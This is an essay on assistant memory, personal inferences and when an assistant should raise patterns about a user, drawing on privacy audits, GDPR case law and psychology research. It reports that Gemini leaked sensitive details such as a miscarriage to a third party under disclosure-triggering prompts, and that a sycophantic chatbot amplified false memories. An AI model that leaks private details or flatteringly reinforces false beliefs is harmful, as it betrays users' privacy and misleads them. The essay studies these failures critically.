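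*CIMemories* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but it tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, though not automatically. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how extra training for helpfulness can make a model worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones, so that it brings up, for example, an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### What commercial assistants keep and show

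*CIMemories* placed the memories directly in the model's input, whereas *FORGETMENOT* examined what real products store. In June and July 2026, its auditors set up free accounts with five assistants for two synthetic people, each with 83 personal details. The details came up during ordinary tasks, and nobody asked the assistants to remember them.

The auditors then deleted the chats but kept the memory. They read the memory page if there was one, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each detail in turn. They counted a detail as stored if any of these checks revealed it. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

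| Assistant | Details stored | Details on the memory page | Direct questions that drew out the detail, memory kept | The same, after deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

ChatGPT's memory page showed about half of what ChatGPT had stored. On average, questions about specific details uncovered 21 percentage points more than the memory pages did. Users can't correct details that they can't see, and an assistant might base its picture of a person partly on those details.

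The results for deletion look even worse, especially for Copilot, where deleting everything made almost no difference to the answers. Delay could partly explain this. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to propagate, and it allows up to 30 days to remove information derived from past chats. The auditors waited two days, so they have shown that deletion can be slow, but not that it never finishes. Slow deletion is still a problem for someone who deletes a memory in the evening and shares a screen the next morning.

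When the details arrived in a pasted document with phrases such as "remember this", Copilot also stored 25 percentage points more of them and Claude 16 points more. An email from Maya's manager that begins "Remember that..." could end up in her profile even if she only wanted a summary. In another test, Gemini sent emails to a third party while the auditors used prompts meant to trigger disclosure. It revealed 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a miscarriage and an estrangement from family after coming out.

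The audit's exact rankings are based on only two synthetic people with free accounts. The products have also changed. Anthropic replaced Claude's memory format during the audit, and Google has since added a memory page to Gemini.

### The law on inferred traits

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, bars companies from processing certain kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These include data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. Debt and trouble with one's manager get only the law's general protection, although Maya might mind a leak about her debts more than one about her hay fever.

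The EU Court of Justice has read Article 9's list broadly enough to cover inferences. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could fall under Article 9, because the name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer may be buying for somebody else. A stored guess that Maya is depressed would therefore very probably count as health data, even if she isn't. It is unclear how far this goes, but on the broadest reading almost any long chat history would be covered.

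The GDPR also gives people rights over what a company holds about them:

- **Access.** Maya can ask for a copy of her personal data. In 2017 the Court held that personal data can include opinions about a person, such as an examiner's comments on a script. Three years earlier, however, it had excluded the legal analysis in an immigration file, so the status of some inferences remains open to argument.
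- **Rectification.** She can have inaccurate data corrected. This works for a count, since she can show that she asked seven times and not ten. It is much harder to prove that "avoids conflict" is false.
- **Erasure.** She can have data deleted in certain circumstances, for example if she withdraws the consent on which the company relied.
- **Profiling.** The law defines this as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as behaviour, health or performance at work. A memory profile that describes Maya's character fits the definition. But the strictest rules apply only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and a remark in a chat would rarely be one.

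Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that data protection rights cover the data people hand over better than the conclusions companies draw from it. They propose that, before making a high-risk inference, a company should have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. An assistant that inferred "You avoid conflict" from ten requests for help with wording would fail on reliability alone. These three requirements are a good test for anything an assistant stores about somebody's character, although the proposal isn't law and is aimed more at important decisions than at conversation.

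The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to cut compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data while making AI training easier. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, thinks the result weakens data protection. The negotiations aren't over, so the existing rules still apply. Under California's consumer privacy law, inferences used to build a profile of someone are already personal information. *FORGETMENOT* recommends that regulators apply access and deletion rights to everything that can influence an assistant's future behaviour, which would include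 the parts that memory pages leave out.

### Memory and advertising

Advertising gives companies a commercial reason to look for patterns in users' behaviour. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and memory can help select an ad if the user has personalised ads and memory switched on. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before it personalises ads.

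Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that ChatGPT ads were due to reach Europe in late August. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, explains that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires consent for ads that use earlier chats. For ads that use only the current chat and a few basic signals, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest", which needs no consent. OpenAI didn't initially offer ads based on earlier chats in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, found in early December that Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target ads on Facebook and Instagram, while Claude and the Gemini app show no ads.

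OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, grief, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. This protects users who write openly about these subjects. Maya doesn't mention hardship when she asks for cheap dinners and bicycle prices, so ads can appear beside those requests, including ads for personal loans from approved American advertisers. No evidence shows that OpenAI infers hardship from scattered requests to sell loans. But its published rules apply to the conversation where an ad appears, and they don't clearly prohibit using a pattern assembled from many other conversations.

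### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a system built specifically to notice patterns across conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs that a user might commit suicide, self-harm or hurt someone else. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and doesn't use them for personalisation. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a note and how long to take it into account.

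The argument for the summaries is that a dangerous request can look ordinary by itself. A question about medicine doses means something different if the same person wrote about wanting to die two days earlier. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so an improvement of around 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries rarely disrupt ordinary conversations.

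Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is the worrying one, and it could come from quite different results. Perhaps two-thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest 5, which would mean the errors were small. If the scale starts at 1, the same average could also come from one note in six being badly wrong and the others perfect. A wrong note might lead ChatGPT to refuse a harmless question from a novelist or a nurse, who would not know why.

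They would also have no obvious way to find out. OpenAI describes no way for users to read or correct a safety summary. This use of earlier context continues when memory is off and can extend to temporary chats. Some secrecy could protect people, since someone planning violence could otherwise delete the warning signs, and an abusive partner with access to the account could read about a victim's despair. These risks justify delaying access or requiring an extra identity check better than they justify hiding the summaries permanently. If OpenAI keeps such summaries about people in Europe, the summaries appear to be health data, and users would normally have a right to a copy.

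Most of the design would still suit more ordinary patterns. An assistant could keep its count of Maya's requests for one stated purpose and delete it after a month. But she should be able to see that count whenever she likes, because the case for hiding a note depends on a life-threatening emergency, and an email to a manager isn't one.

### Defaults for each kind of information

The choice for each kind of information comes down to four options. The following defaults seem reasonable for a general assistant:

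| Default | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Never store | Passwords and identity numbers; guesses about health, sexuality or beliefs; verdicts on character; other people's secrets |
| Store but do not raise | Short-lived safety notes; details shared for one task that the user may want to resume |
| Raise only when asked | Patterns in personal chats; anything about money, relationships or conflict at work |
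| Raise freely | Stated preferences; practical facts; habits in routine tasks; goals the user has asked the assistant to track |

Guesses about health belong in the top row because they are the most sensitive and have the weakest evidence. A diagnosis that the user states and asks the assistant to remember can move down the table. "Raise freely" also has limits. A preference for short emails is safe to mention on a shared screen, but a goal of drinking less isn't, even if the user asked for reminders.

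Maya's ten requests fall under "raise only when asked" because they concern conflict at work. The drawback of this default is that she won't think to ask about the pattern if she hasn't noticed it. An assistant could partly address this by asking once, when she turns memory on, whether she would like to hear about problems she keeps returning to. She could then allow it for work and refuse it for her marriage.

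No fixed table will suit everybody. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that recipes are a passing question for one person and a long project for another. It found that memory systems would retain far more of what matters if they knew which conversations to keep for each user, but that automatic methods of choosing achieved only a little of this gain. The paper addresses limited storage space rather than privacy, but software is unlikely to be better at guessing what embarrasses someone. Users therefore need a simple way to move any item to another row, and the assistant should apply the change to what it infers as well as to what it stores.

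## Checking that the pattern is real

Suppose Maya has told the assistant she wants to hear about problems she keeps returning to. This gives it permission to mention her ten requests, but it could still be wrong about them. The requests show what she brought to the assistant. How well they reflect her life at work depends on which days she chose to write, what happened afterwards, and how the software processed her words.

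### What people choose to write about

Suppose Maya has some conflict with her manager on ten of the 60 days she works over twelve weeks. She writes to the assistant on eight of those ten days and on two of the 50 calm ones. Conflict therefore comes up in 80% of her chats but happens on only 17% of her working days. An assistant that reads only the chats could conclude that she is in almost constant trouble at work.

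The distortion comes entirely from selective disclosure: she writes on 80% of conflict days and 4% of calm ones. Suppose conflict occurs on a share *c* of days, and she writes on a share *a* of conflict days and a share *b* of calm days. Conflict's share of her chats is then

*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

If conflict happens on some days but not all, this equals *c* only when *a* = *b*. The assistant knows the share of chats but not *a* or *b*, because it has no record of the days when Maya doesn't write. From the chats alone, it can work out only that she had conflict on between eight and 58 days. Remembering the ten chats more accurately wouldn't narrow that range.

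Real conversations seem to show the same tendency. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, covering up to 120 days per person. They observe that people tell a companion about their family, health and worries, but almost never volunteer demographic facts. People who use companions may not resemble people who want help with emails, but few in either group would open a chat just to say that their day was fine.

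The assistant can avoid the mistake by limiting its claims to the chats themselves. It can truthfully tell Maya "Eight of your last ten chats about work mentioned a disagreement", but not "You're in conflict with your manager most of the time". It could also ask her how things go on the days when she doesn't write. A rise in the number of such chats is slightly better evidence than the number itself, because it compares Maya with her earlier self, though she may just be writing more because she has come to find the assistant useful. Selective disclosure matters much less for Daniel, because his late-night chats are themselves the behaviour he wants to change.

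### When most flags are wrong

An assistant with millions of users checks many people who don't have the pattern it is looking for. Suppose 10% of users avoid conflict in a way that hurts them, and a detector flags 80% of these people but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

Out of 1,000 users, 100 have the pattern, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 who don't have it. That makes 170 flagged users, 80 of whom (47%) have the pattern. If the assistant mentioned the pattern to every flagged user, it would be wrong slightly more often than right.

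How often a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the pattern is among users. With the same detector, a flag would be right 89% of the time if half of all users had the pattern, but 14% of the time if only 2% did. In this example, reducing false flags would also help more than catching missed cases. If the detector caught every true case, the share of flags that are right would rise only from 47% to 53%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of users without the pattern instead of 10%, that share would rise from 47% to 90%.

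*RealCompanion* contains a real example, although the detector had a different task. It used a message and the three before it to judge whether a good reply needed anything from earlier conversations. Of 1,169 randomly sampled messages, only 40 needed such information. The detector caught six of them. It also raised false alarms on 40 of the other messages, which was fewer than 4% of them but meant that only about 13% of its alarms were right.

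False flags become more likely when an assistant checks for many patterns at once. If it checks somebody for 20 patterns that they don't have, and each check independently has a 10% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 88%. An assistant that flags a pattern therefore has reason to reread the conversations or ask the user a question before announcing a finding.

### What the chat history leaves out or mixes up

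Maya never mentions sending the messages, but that is weak evidence that she didn't send them. If she sent all ten and had a one in twenty chance of mentioning each one, there would still be a 60% chance that she never mentioned any. People rarely refer back to earlier conversations, as the random sample above showed, so an assistant will usually have to ask what happened.

Some of the requests may not be Maya's. If her husband uses the same account to complain about his own manager, the software may combine two people's ordinary complaints and wrongly conclude that Maya is unhappy at work. Researchers also have trouble telling users apart. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used internet addresses to group real chats by user, though a household or an office can share an address. A sudden change of employer, job title or writing style should make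 an assistant doubt that it is dealing with one person.

Even when Maya did write the request, it may not be about her. She may be asking for a friend or writing dialogue for a story. Models can usually recognise fiction when they are tested on it. In *ZifaMem* (2026), a company's study of its own memory system, Fang, Xu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled fiction and reality correctly in 96% to 98% of 100 test items. Errors can arise when software extracts facts and nobody has asked whether the text is fiction. Zhang, Liu and August describe a model that recorded five years of marketing experience for a user who had requested a fictional cover letter.

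They also measured how often such mistakes occur. A model read real and synthetic chat histories and listed lasting facts about each user, and three people judged whether the chats supported them. The share of facts the judges found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for real chats than for synthetic ones. Another model sorted the 1,225 uncertain cases by cause. In 54%, the first model had overgeneralised, for example by recording that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In 20%, the visible conversation contained no support for the fact, and in 16%, the first model had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user. The judges agreed only modestly, so these percentages are rough, but overgeneralisation was by far the most common cause.

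Overgeneralising from one event is also the greatest risk to Maya. The assistant might record one bad afternoon as "had a conflict with her manager", then rewrite it as "has conflicts with her manager", and finally as "struggles with authority". Each change is small, but the last entry no longer includes the date needed to check it. The assistant may also count the same afternoon several times if several summaries describe it.

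Checking facts before storing them helps a good deal. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small model on the human judgments to spot unsupported facts, then sent those facts back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. The model also wrongly flagged many sound facts, but rewording a sound fact more cautiously does little harm.

Other entries were once accurate but are now out of date. Maya, for example, may have a new manager. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 bad recommendations from the best memory system in its test and traced 16 to outdated information. One simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still suggested a historical biography. As a precaution, the software in *MemFit* (Piehl and Ye, 2026) keeps each message word for word with its date and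 never overwrites an old fact with a new one. It uses summaries only as an index to the messages. The model then sees the old and new facts in order and can tell which is current.

### How well memory systems recall, count and infer

Tests of memory systems give some idea of how common these errors are. The scores vary enormously, mostly because the tasks do.

*Eywa* (2026) reports one system's results on LongMemEval, a widely used set of 500 questions about long chat histories. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) followed information through six memory systems, checking what each one stored, whether it updated old entries, and how well it supported answers. Uddin and colleagues simulated conversations over a week, a month and three months, and took points off for relying on outdated information. In *HABIT-Bench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) spread clues about the habits of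 114 synthetic users over hundreds of conversations and asked models which of four actions suited the user. The clues included exceptions, changes of habit, and suggestions from the assistant that the user had never accepted. In *RealCompanion*, three AI agents read each person's full history and described that person.

| Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact that the user stated | 100% | *Eywa* |
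| Give the current version of a fact that changed | 96% | *Eywa* |
| Reason about dates and order | 87% | *Eywa* |
| Combine several conversations | 84% | *Eywa* |
| Store accurate entries | 32–62% | Chen and colleagues |
| Update an entry correctly | 5–62% | Chen and colleagues |
| Reason over three months of conversations | 1–11 out of 100 | Uddin and colleagues |
| Choose the action that fits a habit | 27–34% (chance is 25%) | *HABIT-Bench* |
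| Describe a person without unsupported additions | 56–59% of entries matched | Behnam and colleagues |

The ranges for Chen and colleagues come from the shorter of their two sets of conversations. MemOS, the tested system that updated entries best, belongs to a company that helped write the test. Several of these tests used older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so current assistants probably recall facts better than the lower scores indicate.

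Neither the top nor the bottom of this table shows the true state of memory. Uddin and colleagues calculate that 85% of LongMemEval's questions need evidence from at most two earlier conversations, while their own three-month questions need about 28 on average. Maya's count falls in between because it needs all ten of her requests. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each request, independently of the others, it has only a 35% chance of finding all ten. *Beyond Static Dialogues* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of memory systems, where one missed entry is enough to cause an undercount.

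An assistant can find all the evidence and still get the answer wrong. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) attributed three-quarters of 118 wrong answers on LongMemEval to reasoning and the rest to retrieval. But Uddin and colleagues used questions whose evidence was much more scattered, and all 25 of the reasoning errors they examined involved missing evidence. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent running on deepseek-v4-flash got none of the counting tasks right, even with hints on how to organise its notes.

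*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) offers a fairly good remedy for counting errors. The model writes a precise description of the events that qualify, and ordinary software adds them up. This raised the share of exact answers by 13.8 percentage points in a test on the histories of 99 software projects. For Maya, the description might be "requests for help wording a message to her manager, at most one per day, excluding holiday forms". Anyone who disagrees with the total can then check whether the problem is in the description or in the search for matching events.

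There is no simple way to work out what a pattern means. In *HABIT-Bench*, the larger of the two main models chose correctly only 39% to 58% of the time even when the researchers gave it the relevant evidence. When they told it the habit and the required action, it scored 98% or more. So inferring the right habit from partial evidence is hard in itself, apart from any difficulty in searching a long history, which is a good argument for asking the user what the habit is.

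In *RealCompanion*, the agents' personality descriptions erred more by adding entries than by missing them. The agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5, recovered 86% to 89% of the reference description, but for every 100 correct entries, they added 70 to 80 that the reference lacked. A model pipeline drafted the reference and people then reviewed it, so an extra entry isn't necessarily false, but a careful reading of the same conversations hadn't supported it.

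Repeated runs of the same agent overlapped by 93% to 95%, and different agents agreed with each other more than with the reference. The models tend to make the same additions, so running the analysis again or asking a second model is a weak check.

Conversation can still reveal something about personality. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study that predicted personality traits from more than three million job interview transcripts. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the real scores, which is well above chance but accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people. The same paper describes AI agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, which reproduced the participants' answers with 85% accuracy. But an interviewer asks about a broad range of topics, including ones the person wouldn't have thought to discuss. Ten requests for help with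 an email are a much narrower sample, which Maya selected herself.

Some systems also discourage the model from saying it doesn't know. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) includes an answering prompt that tells the model not to abstain, and to answer questions about a person's traits with "a few short descriptive traits". This may raise scores on a test that gives no credit for abstaining, but it would be reckless in an assistant that talks to Maya about her character.

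A better format would tie each pattern to a situation. *Before You Say It* (2026) records recurring links between situations and behaviour and estimates the probability of each. A note such as "When a message concerns her workload, she usually asks for a softer version" is easier to check than "She is unassertive", and it doesn't imply anything about how she talks to her sister.

### Why the user's agreement proves little

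Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people agree far too easily with descriptions of themselves, so asking Maya whether she agrees with the assistant's interpretation is a weak check. If the assistant suggests that she avoids conflict, she may reply, "Wow, that's so true," even if she doesn't.

The psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) reports that the students accepted an average of 10.2 statements as true, and that 34 of them rated the whole sketch 4 or 5 out of 5. All but one accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

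This readiness to accept vague descriptions as accurate is now called the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. Most people are sometimes critical of themselves, so the students had reason to agree with that description, but they mistakenly credited the test with an insight into them in particular. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and still rated the test 4 out of 5.

In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985), Dickson and Kelly reviewed the experiments that followed. People generally rated a description higher when researchers said it was written specifically for them, or when it was favourable. An assistant with memory presents everything as specific to the user, with good reason. It could also make almost any claim more acceptable by flattering her. Maya might dispute "You avoid conflict" but accept "You care about keeping the peace", although the ten requests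 are equally weak evidence for both.

The effect carries over to AI. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a thesis, found that positive responses made people judge fictitious AI predictions to be more valid, personal, reliable and useful. On Chinese social media, some people who use the chatbot DeepSeek for fortune-telling call it "scarily" accurate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes this largely to the Forer effect and confirmation bias, and adds that people are more likely to post about a striking success than a dull failure.

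Dickson and Kelly found that people often have no trouble telling true feedback from false when it is specific. In one study they reviewed, participants who were asked directly could also recognise that a description was accurate but not unique to them. Forer likewise concluded that judging a whole personality sketch misleads people more than judging its statements one at a time. A question about a specific event, such as "Did you send the message on 12 March?", is therefore a better check than "Does this sound like you?", which is nearly worthless.

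Even specific questions can distort people's memories if they contain the answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, through a written survey, a scripted chatbot or a language-model chatbot. One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had arrived on foot. The researchers had told the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them, so if someone said yes, it praised them and described what the camera had probably recorded.

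On average, people had false memories on this share of the five misleading points:

| Condition | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Immediately afterwards, the difference in false memories between the survey and scripted-chatbot groups was small enough to be chance, so there is little sign that a chat window is harmful by itself. The leading questions caused some of the false memories, and the language-model chatbot's enthusiastic agreement apparently added more. A week later, people who had used that chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who had seen no misleading questions.

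This was an extreme design, and Maya knows far more about her manager than the participants knew about the robbery in the video. But months of small disagreements are also easier to reinterpret than a single event. "Why did you back down again in March?" assumes that she backed down and that she had done so before. If she answers it and the assistant warmly agrees with her explanation, the exchange may create a memory that supports the pattern. The assistant could instead ask "What happened after we wrote the message in March?", which assumes almost nothing. Maya's account is also better evidence if she gives it before she hears the assistant's theory.

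Her disagreement isn't decisive either, since people also reject accurate information they dislike. But it should count for more than her agreement, because she knows about all the days when she didn't write. If she says she sent the messages, the assistant has no basis for insisting she didn't.

### A minimum standard of evidence

To say how often Maya does something, an assistant needs a dated list of occasions, each linked to what she wrote and not just to a summary of it. The designer or the model should set the counting rule before seeing the total, and ordinary software should do the adding. The count should exclude other people's requests, fiction and duplicates. The remark should state what the assistant counted and where it looked: "I can find seven chats since early March in which you asked for help wording a message to your manager." An assistant that can search the full chat history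 can often meet this standard, but not for events outside the chats, so it shouldn't tell Maya how often she and her manager argue.

To interpret a pattern, the assistant needs a reliable estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. It also needs to know what happened afterwards and how Maya behaves with other people, which her ten requests don't show. It should also have looked for occasions that don't fit the pattern. *HABIT-Bench* attaches useful conditions to a habit: when it applies, what the exceptions are, whether it is still current, and whether the user endorses it. The evidence must also support the interpretation better than it supports other explanations, such as a manager who punishes complaints.

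Assistants can rarely meet this standard from memory alone. They may get closer if Maya answers open questions about what she did and why. Until then, an honest assistant would either state only how often the behaviour occurred or offer its interpretation as one of several possibilities and make it easy for her to say no.

To diagnose a condition such as social anxiety disorder, a qualified clinician has to establish how long the symptoms have lasted and how much they interfere with the person's life, and rule out other explanations. Chats selected by the user provide little of this information, and most disorders are uncommon enough to make the base-rate problem severe. A general assistant can almost never meet this standard, so it shouldn't offer its own diagnosis. If Maya says that dread of her manager has kept her awake for a month, the assistant can repeat what she said and suggest that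 she talk to a doctor, without naming a condition.

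## Choosing when and how to raise a pattern

Suppose the assistant has accurately counted Maya's ten requests, and she has agreed to hear about problems she keeps returning to. It still has to decide what to say and whether to say it now, when she wants a message written. Counsellors have argued over a similar decision for decades, mostly about clients who drink too much. Their research favours helping people compare their behaviour with their own goals over arguing with them. The research doesn't settle whether an assistant should comment at all when someone asked only for a draft, which is a dispute about paternalism. For most users, a reasonable approach is to offer once to discuss the pattern and drop the subject if they decline.

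### Confrontation in addiction treatment

In the 1960s and 1970s, many American addiction programmes used harsh confrontation as therapy. White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, trace the practice to voluntary communities of people in recovery. It later spread to professionals with authority over their clients, which greatly increased the potential for abuse. White and Miller quote a 1983 newspaper report about a company executive whose colleagues surrounded him at a surprise meeting and threatened to fire him unless he got help. When he tried to deny having a drinking problem, the medical director said, "Shut up and listen," and told him that alcoholics are liars.

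This method was cruel, and it also left the executive no way to show that he didn't have a problem, because his denial counted as a symptom. An assistant can make the same mistake even when it is polite. If Maya replies that she sent all ten messages, and the assistant treats her reply as more avoidance, nothing she says can correct the assistant.

William Miller, the psychologist who co-wrote that history, came across an alternative partly by accident. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes how he trained nine counsellors for a trial of behaviour therapy with problem drinkers. He taught them techniques for controlling drinking and how to listen with empathy. Three supervisors then watched them work and ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The rankings predicted about two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later (r = 0.82). With only nine counsellors,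 one or two unusual ones could have shifted that figure considerably, but Miller found the link strong enough to change the direction of his research.

Miller and his colleague Stephen Rollnick developed the approach into motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. It assumes that most people with a troublesome habit have mixed feelings about it. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it, and may believe those arguments more firmly after saying them aloud. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Abuse Treatment* (1999), a US government guide for clinicians, describes motivation as something people do rather than something they have. On that view, a conversation can strengthen or weaken motivation.

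The part of motivational interviewing closest to pattern confrontation is called developing discrepancy. The counsellor asks what the client wants, repeats it back, and then mentions it alongside the client's own account of what they do, without drawing a conclusion. For example, a father might say that he wants to be patient with his children and, ten minutes later, that he shouts at them when he has been drinking. The counsellor could reply, "You want to be patient with them, and the evenings when you drink are the hardest." The father decides whether the two conflict and what to do about it. In control theory terms, he sets the standard and judges how far his behaviour is from it, and the counsellor only helps him see both at once.

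An assistant could do something similar if Maya has told it what she wants. Suppose she wrote in the first week that she hoped to hand over one of her three projects. The assistant could ask, "In March you wanted to hand over one of your projects. Where has that got to?" It would be recalling a dated statement in her own words, and it wouldn't need to mention the ten requests. If she never stated a goal, the assistant would have to ask what she wants, because it has nothing to compare her requests with.

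### What the trials found

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, compared confrontation with a gentler style. They offered a two-session checkup to 42 problem drinkers (18 women and 24 men) and randomly assigned them to three groups. Two groups got the checkup immediately, one from a directive, confrontational counsellor and the other from a client-centred counsellor, who let the client lead. The third group had to wait. Overall, people cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks, and the reduction lasted for a year. Those who had the checkup immediately improved significantly more than those still waiting.

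The two styles didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking, so the trial doesn't show that confrontational counselling made people drink more. But with about 14 people in each group, it would probably have detected only a very large difference.

Clients of the confrontational counsellors showed significantly more resistance in the session recordings, and clients who resisted more did worse a year later. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking after a year (r = 0.65). If that correlation covers all 42 people, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.43 to 0.80, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

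Cause and effect are harder to establish because the researchers randomly assigned the counselling style but not how often a counsellor confronted each person. Counsellors may have confronted the heaviest or most stubborn drinkers most. The firmest causal finding is that a confrontational style provokes resistance. The checkup helped in either style, which is somewhat reassuring for the use of assistants, but these people had come to have their drinking assessed, whereas Maya came for a draft.

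In their later review, White and Miller concluded that no clinical trial in four decades of research had shown that confrontational counselling worked. Several studies had documented harm, particularly to vulnerable people. Miller isn't a neutral judge, because he helped to create the main alternative, but a single successful trial would have disproved their conclusion.

Motivational interviewing has modest effects too. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) combined 119 studies and found that the method outperformed weak comparisons, such as a waiting list or a leaflet, by about 0.28 standard deviations. It had no significant advantage over other specific treatments. An assistant that borrows its methods might therefore help slightly more people and annoy fewer of them, but it is unlikely to change anyone dramatically.

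Some evidence also suggests that confrontation can help if the right person does it. Polcin, Mulia and Jones (2012), in *Substance Users' Perspectives on Helpful and Unhelpful Confrontation*, interviewed 38 people about times when others had warned them about their drinking or drug use. Interviewees found a warning helpful when it seemed legitimate, came from someone they trusted and respected, and offered hope and practical support. Warnings didn't help when they were hostile or hypocritical, or came from someone the interviewee was already fighting with. Some interviewees valued persistent, blunt confrontation. Most were already in recovery, so the study probably heard less from people whom confrontation had driven away.

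An assistant can offer practical support immediately, and some users trust it. But it hasn't seen Maya at work and won't have to live with the result if she confronts her manager, so it has less standing to point out her pattern. A colleague who has watched her workload grow for a year can be much blunter.

### When an adult only wanted a draft

Paternalism usually means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Maya is an adult who asked for help with a message. If she took ten job applications to a print shop, she would be surprised if the clerk asked why she kept applying. She can reasonably expect the same restraint from software.

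On the usual definition, a remark to Maya isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't stop her from doing anything. But the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can be paternalistic because of its motive, when someone substitutes their judgement for another person's on a matter that is properly that person's to decide. On Shiffrin's view, the assistant could insult Maya by treating her working life as its business, even though she can ignore what it says.

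Suppose a friend had helped Maya with all ten drafts, noticed the pattern in week three, and politely gone on correcting commas. If Maya found this out in week eight, she might well ask why her friend had kept quiet. The friend left Maya free to choose but withheld a fact that could have changed her choice. John Stuart Mill, who generally opposed interference, thought that anyone could stop a person from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them. If the danger was only a risk, he thought people should warn the person and then let them decide. By that reasoning, telling Maya about the pattern once helps her choose, but telling her again after she has heard it starts to look like pressure.

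People expect different things from a print shop and a friend, and assistants have no settled role. According to Axios, chatbots are becoming a work tool, search engine, confidant and coach all at once. The same person might use an assistant like a print shop one day and like a friend another. The assistant therefore has to decide when and how to raise a pattern based on what each user has asked for and what is at stake.

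Nothing terrible will happen to Maya if the assistant waits a few days, and the pattern may be harmless. She has agreed in general to hear about recurring problems, so the assistant can finish the draft and ask once whether she wants to discuss this one. Without that agreement, it should wait until she brings up the subject, for example by writing that nothing ever changes at work. She might then never hear about the pattern, but that seems less harmful than having assistants comment uninvited, and often wrongly, on millions of people's working lives.

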